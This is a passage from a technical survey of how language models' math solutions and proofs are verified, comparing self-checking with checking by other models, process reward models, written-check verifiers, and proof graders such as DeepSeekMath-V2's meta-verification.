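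The compute saved depends on how often the discriminative model's score is close to 0 or 1, and how often such scores are right. A process model trained with cross-entropy suits this better than an outcome model trained with a ranking loss, whose scores have no fixed meaning.

In both studies, the compute-heavy verifier was never wrong. On HMMT, it compared the answer with the key, and Kiyani and colleagues treat their compute-heavy verifier's judgment as the truth. A generative verifier's written checks contain mistakes, which matter most on hard problems. Suppose 5% of a solver's solutions are right, and the verifier approves all the right solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. It then approves almost as many wrong solutions as right ones, so a system that stops at the first approval returns a wrong answer nearly half the time.

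## Can the model that wrote the solution check it?

A model can improve its answers by checking its own solutions, but the improvement is often small because the model tends to mark its own mistakes as correct. A checker from a different model family usually helps more, though some of that advantage may come from the checker being a stronger model.

### What can a checker share with the solver?

A checker can share the solver's weights, model family, or context. Models in the same family, such as a large Qwen model and the smaller one it checks, were probably trained on much of the same data. A checker that shares the solver's context still has the conversation that produced the solution.

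| Arrangement | Same weights | Same family | Same context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver rereads its solution in the same conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The solver gets its solution in a new conversation | Yes | Yes | No |
| A larger or smaller model from the family checks it | No | Yes | No |
| A model from another family checks it | No | No | No |

A new conversation doesn't include the earlier reasoning, so the model can't simply follow it again when checking the solution. But if the model tends to miss the word "each" in Tim's streaming problem, it may miss it again.

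Qwen's process reward models don't fit neatly into one row. PRM-7B, for example, is a further-trained copy of the solver whose solutions it ranked.

### The case for using one model

Using one model to both write and check solutions takes less memory than using two. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, and a separate checker of the same size would take another 14. The written checks are just as long with a shared model, though, so writing them takes as much computation.

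Checking can also be easier than solving. Solving the earlier problem about $\cos 568^\circ$ takes some trigonometry, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 152 works. Some problems have no such shortcut. To check that an octagon has 20 diagonals, you more or less have to count them again.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two skills in *Is PRM Necessary?* by having four models solve the problems in ProcessBench and judge the solutions that come with them. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments, calculated from their counts.

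| Model | On problems it solved | On problems it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.9 | 30.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.7 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9 | 69.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.2 | 71.8 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that solving and judging are closely linked skills. Part of the link must come from the difficulty of the problems, since hard problems are harder both to solve and to check. The right-hand column is more encouraging for self-checking, because the three models that reason at length judged most solutions correctly even when they couldn't solve the problem. But other models had written those solutions, so the test doesn't show how well a model finds its own mistakes.

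### What has changed since 2023?

Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that accuracy sometimes fell when they tried. A review can easily do more harm than good if most answers are already right. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, then fixes 5 of its wrong answers but spoils 8 of its right ones, it ends up with 77.

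Later models can notice some errors without help. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that when researchers inserted errors into reasoning on GSM8K, MATH-500 and similar problems, every model recovered some of the time, including models with no advertised training in self-correction. But errors inserted into a model's own reasoning cut success rates by an average of 61.6 percentage points, excluding DeepSeek-R1. An inserted error may also be easier to notice than one the model made itself.

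Reinforcement learning on mathematics has since produced models that stop to recheck their work while solving problems. But *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier analyses found most of these apparent checks have little effect on the final answer. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that scale does not consistently improve self-verification, and that larger Llama models mostly trade one kind of misjudgment for another.

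### Measuring what a checker adds

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of self-checking with checking by other models. It tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as both solvers and checkers. None had been specially trained as a verifier. Each checker got the problem and a "student's answer" in a new prompt, reasoned in writing and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". A model checking its own answer therefore had the same weights but a new context.

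The nine benchmarks were GSM8K, 963 AIME problems, GPQA, two parts of MMLU, a set of commonsense questions and three sets of generated puzzles (Sudoku, matrix multiplication and logical formulas).

Their main measure, verifier gain, is the checker's precision minus the solver's accuracy. Precision is the share of approved solutions that are right. If the solver is right with probability $a$, and the checker approves a fraction $t$ of right solutions and $f$ of wrong ones, then

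$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f} - a.$$

Suppose a solver writes 100 solutions, of which 60 are right, and two checkers judge them.

| Checker | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Correct verdicts | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 77% | 74.0% | 14.0 |
| B | 42 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 76% | 87.5% | 27.5 |

The checkers are almost equally accurate, but B's gain is nearly twice as large because it approves so few wrong solutions. The gain is meant to predict what happens when the solver keeps writing solutions until the checker approves one. It does not account for the extra attempts, which would average 2.1 solutions with B and 1.3 with A.

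The formula can also overestimate the gain when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the solver always gets one problem right and always gets another wrong, and the checker approves every right solution and 20% of the wrong ones. The formula gives a gain of 33 points, but the actual gain is zero, because the solver keeps trying the second problem until the checker approves a wrong answer.

Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 pairs of solver and checker, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher predicted gain tended to improve more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three. The measure therefore seems good for ranking pairs, but a correlation doesn't show that it predicts the size of each gain accurately.

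### Which checkers helped most?

Models gained least from checking their own solutions, slightly more when the checker was another model from the same family, and most when it came from a different family. Better solvers were more accurate checkers overall, but they didn't gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely than weaker solvers to approve wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to approve wrong solutions from other families.

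A comparison of Qwen models before and after post-training, which trains a base model to follow instructions and reason, gave a similar result. Post-training raised the Qwen3 models' average solving accuracy by 35.4%. It also made them approve more of their own mistakes and gain less from self-verification, while the gains from using them to check other model families' solutions rose.

Checking helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on recalling facts, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it by reasoning.

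Part of the gap between self-checking and cross-family checking comes from differences in solver accuracy. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Suppose an unbiased checker approves 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Keeping only the solutions it approves raises accuracy by 7.6 points for a solver that starts at 90%, and by 35 points for one that starts at 40%. In Lu and colleagues' averages, a strong model that checks itself is always checking a strong solver, while many of the solvers it checks from other families are weak, so it would appear to help other families more even if it had no bias.

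The comparison between same-family and cross-family checking is fairer, since both include large models checking small ones. But the study counts a base model and its post-trained version as separate families, and its "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. These overlaps probably make the measured difference smaller than it would be if the families were unrelated.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting the text to numerical vectors. Checkers approved more wrong solutions from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. When the checker and solver came from different model families, greater similarity also went with lower gain. A second measure, based on the probability the checker assigned to the solver's text, gave the same result across families, but within families the gain rose slightly with similarity.

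### Do reasoning models leave themselves nothing to find?

Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gain little from self-verification because they have already checked their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama3's and Qwen2.5's.

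This evidence doesn't establish the explanation. A solution counts as checked if it includes a phrase like "wait" or "mistake", even if the model never tested a step. The comparison also covers only four model families, which differ in training and ability as well as in how often they use these phrases. Qwen3 and DeepSeek are the stronger solvers, so they have less room to improve. A better test would take one model, suppress the checks it makes while solving, and see whether a separate check then helps more.

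The explanation may still be partly right. If a model has already caught its easy mistakes, the remaining ones are the ones it can't detect, and it will tend to approve them later. But those mistakes may be hard for any checker to spot. To show that a model favors its own errors, researchers have to account for how hard each solver's errors are to detect.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tests whether models approve their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, using questions about medical images, not mathematics. Its statistical model accounts for some checkers being lenient in general and some solvers making more convincing errors. With both accounted for, all six checkers still had higher odds of approving a wrong answer when it was their own, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53. If a checker would approve 30% of comparable wrong answers from another model, those ratios correspond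 to approving 50% to 79% of its own.

### Picking the best of its own solutions

Feng and colleagues tested self-checking on competition mathematics. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote 64 solutions per problem and then chose the best of its own, a method the paper calls Self-PRM. For comparison, Qwen's PRM-72B also ranked the solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. CNMO 2024 is a Chinese olympiad set.

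| Solver | Answer chosen by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | CNMO 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Voting | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| QwQ-32B | PRM-72B | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| QwQ-32B | QwQ-32B | 90.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Voting | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | PRM-72B | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 each gained only two AIME problems in total over voting. Feng and colleagues say they gained because a model's judgments fit its own reasoning better than an outside PRM's do. But both models are also better than PRM-72B at finding errors in other models' solutions, with F1 scores of 83.7 and 83.5 on ProcessBench against 78.3. The team didn't have QwQ rank DeepSeek-R1's solutions or the reverse, which would have shown whether the gain came from this fit or from a general ability to find errors.

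The models did poorly at checking their own solutions to the hardest problems. On one CNMO problem, QwQ approved 55 of its 64 solutions, of which only two were right. DeepSeek-R1 approved 39, of which 10 were right. Feng and colleagues take DeepSeek-R1's higher precision (25.6%, against 3.6% for QwQ) as a sign that stronger solvers judge themselves more reliably.

The comparison doesn't account for how many solutions were right in the first place. QwQ had 3 right solutions to that problem and DeepSeek-R1 had 19, so for both models, a solution picked at random from all of them was slightly more likely to be right than one picked from those approved. Totals across all the hard problems that the paper lists for each model are more informative.

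| Model | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 6 of 18 (33%) | 168 of 750 (22%) | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 of 107 (35%) | 165 of 789 (21%) | 18.3% |

The two models were almost equally bad at telling right from wrong. DeepSeek-R1's precision was higher because more of its solutions were right.

Showing a checker its own attempt at the problem can help, but mainly if the checker hasn't learned to reason at length. On ProcessBench, this raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's F1 from 45.1 to 58.8. The second figure is the average of the model's four published scores, which the paper gives as 63.9. QwQ's F1 fell from 83.7 to 83.0, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 83.5 to 81.1. Models that reason at length may already solve the problem during the check, so another attempt adds little and can mislead them when it is wrong.

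### Does learning to solve teach a model to check?

If training on problem solving also improves checking, a developer may not need a separate verifier. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, and tracked both its problem-solving accuracy and its ProcessBench score, which measures error-finding. Both improved together, though on GSM8K and MATH, error-finding rose sharply in the first 80 training steps while accuracy rose more gradually. Some of the early rise may just be the model learning to follow instructions and finish its answers.

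Chen and colleagues conclude the opposite, that training a model to solve problems doesn't teach it to check its own answers. They trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5-Instruct models, one to solve problems and one to judge its own solutions. The judging version earned a reward only for a correct verdict, and its training set had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The table shows how often each version correctly judged solutions written by another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

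| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Learning to solve problems didn't improve the 1.5B model's checking and made the 3B model's worse, but it helped the 7B model almost as much as learning to check did. Feng and colleagues also trained a 7B model. Perhaps a model has to be fairly capable before practice at solving improves its checking.

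### Training one network for both jobs

Zhang and colleagues trained GenRM on both tasks by adding two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}}.$$

The model learns to imitate both correct checks and correct solutions, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the solutions get. Adding solutions to the training data improved checking on GSM8K and both word puzzles, whether or not the verifier wrote out its reasoning, but adding too many made checking worse.

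Learning to check solutions also helped the model produce them. A model trained on both solutions and written checks was more likely to reach a right answer in at least one of several attempts than a model trained on solutions alone. The improvement was larger on the word puzzles, where the training checks had no errors, than on GSM8K.

These results show that one network can learn both to write solutions and to check them. They provide little evidence about self-verification in mathematics, because on GSM8K the verifiers checked Gemini's solutions rather than their own.

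Chen and colleagues' models learned to check their own solutions. The team also tried several ways of combining the two kinds of training. The table shows average solving accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Checking only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every update | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Checking first, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
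| Alternating between the two | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Models trained only to check solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. The 7B model trained to check also wrote much shorter solutions, averaging 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458. But training to solve may not have been a strong baseline, since it raised the 1.5B model's MATH-500 score only from 52.2% to 54.2%, with voting over 32 solutions per problem. Training to check raised it to 55.2%.

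Alternating between solving and checking practice gave better results than solving practice alone at every model size, but training on both tasks in each update lowered the 7B model's score. Chen and colleagues think the solving goal dominates when the two share an update. The extra checking phases require more compute, so part of the gain from alternating could come from additional training.

Training the models to check solutions also made their judgments of their own work more useful. Before training, adding the 1.5B model's verdicts to the vote barely changed its MATH-500 score (52.2% to 52.4%) and lowered its Minerva Math score by 3.6 points. After training, adding them raised MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4% and OlympiadBench from 25.8% to 27.2%, without lowering the Minerva Math score. DeepSeekMath-V2, a system for writing proofs, also trains a model to assess its own work.

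### Training two networks together

A developer can also train a solver and a verifier together without having them share weights. *RL Tango* (2025) does this with two models from the same broad family, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the solver and the general model Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier.

Training alternates between the solver and the verifier, with three solver updates for each verifier update. The verifier writes a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. The solver gets a reward for a correct final answer and smaller rewards or penalties for its steps. In a solution with $K$ steps, each step the verifier approves adds $1/K$ and each step it rejects subtracts $1/K$. The step rewards count for less as training goes on.

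The verifier's own reward depends on whether its overall verdict matches the answer key and whether its output follows the required format. Early in training, most solutions were wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to reject everything. The fix was to give more weight to whichever kind of solution was rarer.

After 200 solver updates, the solver averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% when only final answers earned rewards. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from three problems to six. Both runs had the same number of solver updates, but the one with a verifier used more computing.

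A smaller experiment tested what joint training adds by freezing either the solver or the verifier. The researchers used the same last-letters puzzle as the GenRM team, because a program can mark every step. With the solver frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving. A frozen verifier gave bad feedback, which left the solver worse than one trained without a verifier.

The joint verifier was not especially strong, averaging 43.9 on ProcessBench. *RL Tango* calls this the best result among models of its size, but the comparison leaves out Qwen's PRM-7B, which had scored 73.5 a few months earlier. The paper's results support the claim that a verifier can help train a solver more strongly than the claim that joint training produces verifiers that are good at finding errors.

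### Reviewing work outside mathematics

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed programs that AI agents had tested before submitting. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the agent's reference calculation shared an untested assumption or error, so passing the test was weak evidence that the program was correct. That share covers only failed programs, so it doesn't show how often self-checks go wrong overall.

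A model can check its own work more usefully when it has a new context and access to evidence. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model produce ten attempts at tasks such as spreadsheets and legal memos. The same model then checked the attempts in new contexts, where it could open the source files and redo calculations. In one context it examined claims on which the attempts disagreed, and in another it looked for errors they all shared. It then chose an attempt and revised it.

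Average scores rose by 6.2 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 with Claude Opus 4.8. Simply asking the same model to judge the ten attempts raised scores by only 0.1 and 1.0 points, respectively. This fits the 2023 finding, because the files provided the outside feedback that those earlier models lacked. Most mathematics problems don't come with such files, although a checker could still run a calculation in code.

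Agreement between attempts was a poor guide to correctness. In one set of tasks, 34% of the values that all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on were wrong. Choosing among attempts added 0.6 points where they gave the same answer, compared with 6.1 where they disagreed. The context that looked for shared errors missed many of them. In about 70% of the misses, it had checked a correct earlier result, and the error came in a later step.

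*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tried to separate the effect of a new context from that of a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and inserted five errors into each. Claude then reviewed them in the original session or a new one, and models from Google and OpenAI reviewed them too. The study's F1 scores combine the share of inserted errors that a review found with the share of the review's complaints that matched an inserted error.

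| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude, second review in the original session | 21.7 |
| Claude, original session | 27.1 |
| Claude, new session | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 |

The Claude review in a new session and all three outside reviews used only the finished work, without the original request. Starting a new session made little difference, and GPT-5.4's lead over the new-session Claude review could be due to chance. The small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so using a different model isn't enough on its own to improve the review.

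A different model found partly different errors. Of the errors found in either of two new Claude sessions, 52% were found in both. The overlap between Claude and GPT-5.4 was 46%. In the first round, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Claude had inserted the errors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model overlooks its own unintentional mistakes.

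## What changes when the solution is a proof?

A proof has no final answer to vote on or compare with an answer key, so the verifier has to judge the argument itself. The verifiers that currently do this best write out their analysis of the proof, but even they accept many flawed proofs.

Suppose the octagon problem becomes "Prove that a polygon with $n$ corners has $n(n-3)/2$ diagonals." One solution calculates that the formula gives 2, 5 and 9 for four, five and six corners, confirms these by counting, and concludes that the formula holds for every $n$. The formula and calculations are correct, but the proof fails because three cases don't prove a claim about all polygons.

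All attempts at this problem end in the same statement, so majority voting can't distinguish between them. Monte Carlo labeling also fails, because a program can't identify which of eight completions succeeded by checking their final statements. Nor can a generative verifier check a proof by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, as GenRM did with the problem about Jim's age.

### Do discriminative verifiers work on proofs?

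Pandit and colleagues also had six PRMs and 23 generative verifiers judge whole solutions and single steps on Hard2Verify, the benchmark where PRM-72B did poorly at finding the first wrong step. Open-ended problems account for 78.5% of the solutions. The table shows F1 scores, which again combine accuracy on right and wrong cases. Random verdicts would score 50.

| Verifier | Verdict | Is the whole solution right? | Is each step right? |
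|---|---|---|---|
| PRM-7B | Number | 57.6 | 42.4 |
| PRM-72B | Number | 64.9 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Written | 46.9 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Written | 70.1 | 52.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Written | 83.3 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5 | Written | 89.5 | 85.8 |

PRM-72B did much better than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose critiques helped select its training data, so some of what it learned carries over to proofs. But gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model that reasons at length, beat PRM-72B by 18 points on whole solutions.

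The scores for single steps are a little unfair to Qwen's PRMs. Pandit and colleagues count every step that relies on an earlier mistake as wrong, whereas Qwen's training data stopped at the first error. The scores for whole solutions avoid this problem, because one rejected step is enough to reject a solution.

Qwen's PRMs were also trained on problems with known answers, so these results don't show how well a discriminative verifier trained on proofs would do. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this, in a small experiment on about 3,000 proofs with human verdicts from the Open Proof Corpus (OPC). A small language model turned each problem and proof into a list of numbers, and a two-layer network learned to predict the verdict.

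This classifier judged 75.3% of 292 test proofs correctly, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. OPC-R1-8B, a larger generative verifier trained on the same corpus, scored 83.8%, and human graders scored about 90.4%.

The classifier probably hadn't learned to follow a proof, though. Mahdavi and colleagues also tried a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row and isn't about a triangle. It scored 65.1%, ahead of GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, put three hyphens between sections.

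No published study seems to compare discriminative and generative verifiers of the same size trained on the same large set of proofs. The evidence favours verifiers that write out their checks, but most of it comes from models that also differ in other ways.

### Judging one proof at a time

Because a single dataset can be misleading, Mahdavi and colleagues used several. They tested verdicts on the 292 OPC proofs, on 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions, and on 429 proofs that experts had graded from 0 to 7, counting a grade of 6 or 7 as correct. The set of 204 proofs had the most reliable labels.

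They also added solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. For each problem, half the solutions reach the right answer and half reach a wrong one. A judge gains nothing on this set by relying on the topic or on one model's writing style.

The table shows the precision and recall of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on the 204 competition proofs and the numerical problems. Each judgment is the majority of five verdicts. Recall is the share of correct solutions that the model accepts.

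| Prompt | Proofs: precision | Proofs: recall | Numerical: precision | Numerical: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, from ProcessBench | 18.3 | 99.9 | 58.2 | 74.9 |
| OPC | 22.9 | 100.0 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| Strict olympiad grader | 57.6 | 87.1 | 64.9 | 15.5 |
| OPC, after reinforcement learning | 54.0 | 94.6 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| Strict, after reinforcement learning | 49.7 | 95.8 | 66.3 | 22.7 |

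With the general prompt, more than four in five of the proofs the model accepted were wrong. Just switching to the strict prompt tripled the precision. The strict prompt tells the model to act as a verifier, not a solver, and to report every gap in the justification.

Mahdavi and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning on the OPC training proofs, rewarding verdicts that matched the human ones. Training made the choice of prompt matter much less, but neither trained version beat the untrained model with the strict prompt on a combined measure of precision and recall.

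On the numerical problems, training with the OPC prompt raised precision by only about two points, which is within the noise, while recall fell from 67.4% to 17.2%. The model became stricter without getting much better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it learned to spot signs of a poor proof, such as missing justification, more than mathematical errors. The flat precision is more worrying than the low recall, which isn't necessarily a fault because a solution can reach the right number through an argument with gaps.

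Judging each step separately, and accepting a proof only if every step passed, had a similar effect. With gpt-oss-120b on the 429 graded proofs, precision rose from 73.6% to 89.4% and recall fell from 78.5% to 36.4%.

When correct proofs are rare, a verifier can be highly accurate even though most of the proofs it accepts are wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs written by a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, for two of the hardest problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). All 48 proofs had critical errors. GPT-5 accepted seven of them, which still gave it an accuracy of 85%. Neither taking a majority vote over five checks nor providing a reference solution solved the problem.

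### Choosing the best of many proofs

Choosing the best proof is a different task, because the verifier only has to rank the candidates. Mahdavi and colleagues compared two methods for doing this on 60 problems with eight proofs each and 29 problems with 16 each. The first has the model judge each proof alone many times and averages the verdicts. The second, GenSelect, has the model choose the better of two proofs and repeats this for every pair.

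Neither method was consistently better. The smaller set has 29 problems, so each accounts for 3.4 points, and only 14 had a correct proof to find. Averaging more verdicts per proof helped, up to about 32.

A method that helps a model judge individual proofs doesn't always help it choose among several. When gpt-oss-120b wrote several checks of a proof and then picked the best check, its precision on the 204 competition proofs rose from 46.3% to 54.5%, with some loss of recall. The same method didn't help it choose among proofs, probably because a lenient judge can still rank good proofs above bad ones, so making it stricter changes its verdicts but not the ranking. Even if a model has chosen well among proofs in the past, the proof it chooses may therefore be wrong, which matters most when all the candidates are wrong.

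Both methods take many model calls when there are hundreds of candidates. With 256 proofs, comparing every pair takes 32,640 calls, and judging each proof 32 times takes 8,192. Mahdavi and colleagues instead ran a knockout tournament until 16 proofs were left, then judged each of those 32 times, for a total of roughly 750 calls. They tested this on only one problem, a USAMO problem near the limit of gpt-oss-120b's ability. Their method picked a correct proof half the time, while the baseline never did.

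Longer checks may be a better use of computing than more checks for finding errors within a proof. When Pandit and colleagues let gpt-oss-20b reason for longer, its F1 on individual steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Voting over up to 16 short checks barely changed the score.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to check proofs

On 27 November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a system that uses written checks both to train a solver and to guide it at test time. The researchers began by training a verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write solutions, and had experts score a sample of the solutions. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

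The verifier receives the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It lists any faults it finds and then gives a score $s'$. If the output follows the required format, the reward is $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score.

A verifier could still receive full reward while reporting faults that didn't exist, so Shao and colleagues added *meta-verification*, a second check on whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented fault lowered the reward even when the score was right.

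The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these grades, so grades from experts would have been stronger evidence.

Next came the solver. Left to itself, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore trained it to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. If the verifier gives the proof $s$, the solver gives itself $s'$, and the written assessment gets a grade of $m$, the reward is

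$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

The table shows what this pays when the assessment gets a grade of 1.

| Verifier's score | Solver's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The solver gets a small reward for admitting that its proof has failed, but none for claiming that the failed proof is correct. It gets the most reward by finding and repairing the faults before it finishes.

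As the solver improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. The team had the verifier analyse each new proof many times, and used meta-verification to check whether the reported faults were real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof got a score of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

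For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the analyses from its checks, and wrote a revised proof for each proof-analysis pair. It repeated this up to 16 times, or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

Experts graded the system's best proofs. The system reached gold-medal level at both the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where it solved five of the six problems, and the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the top human score of 90.

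DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and only DeepSeek's solver was trained on that verifier's scores.

Shao and colleagues report that the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. This is stronger evidence against flaws that are easy to notice than against subtle ones. If each check has an independent 20% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that all 64 miss it is less than one in a million. If the chance is 2%, all 64 miss it 27% of the time. Requiring a proof to pass every check also increases the risk of rejecting sound proofs. A verifier that reports a nonexistent fault in 2% of its checks, independently each time, would reject 73% of them, which is a good reason to train against such false alarms.

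### Proof graders in 2026

Newer models still approve too many flawed proofs. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level and had experts check every step. The experts separated fatal errors from errors that a small correction would fix, because the first error in a proof is often not the one that invalidates it. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each verifier's reasons with the experts' notes.

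| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | F1 | F1 if the reasons must also be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was second to GPT-5.5 at writing the undergraduate proofs, but it accepted most of the invalid ones it checked. The last column is lower because verifiers sometimes reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. These figures probably understate how well the models check ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another verifier kept changing its verdict.

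They also trained a verifier with a meta-verification reward and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight of the verifier's checks. (They call this pessimistic verification, but it differs from Shi and Jin's rule.) The verifier reached an F1 of 82.1 on a separate test set, well above GPT-5.5. *ProofVerifier*, an 8-billion-parameter model from February 2026, is a cheaper option. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that the model chose proofs about as well as some commercial models on 18 problems with 48 proofs each.

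Giving partial credit is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and had models grade the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

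Two experts agreed at 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70, and without them the best model reached 0.53. Mahdavi and colleagues had found that such aids made little difference to yes-or-no verdicts on proofs. Both findings can be true, because a grader needs the marking scheme to know how many points a lemma earns, but not to judge whether a proof is correct.

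Ospanov and colleagues improved a model's grading by having it defend every grade from 0 to 7 and then judge the defences, with more checks for the promising ones. Agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used discriminative reward models only to pick among 16 written gradings, which usually worked slightly worse than taking the most common grade.

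Researchers already rely on automatic graders to score other benchmarks. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a set of research-level tasks in theoretical computer science, gives a cheap model the known proof along with the candidate proof, and accepts the candidate if at least three of four verdicts are favourable. This is reasonable when a proof is known, but open problems have no known proof to give the grader.

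### Using Lean to label proofs, or to check them

Lean can be used to label individual proof steps, which can't be done from final answers alone. For *LeanPRM*, Claude models wrote proofs in which each sentence came with a matching step in Lean's formal language, without seeing whether Lean accepted it. Steps before the first one Lean rejects count as correct, and the rejected step and all later ones count as wrong. A second model discarded failures caused only by the formal code. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human labelling.

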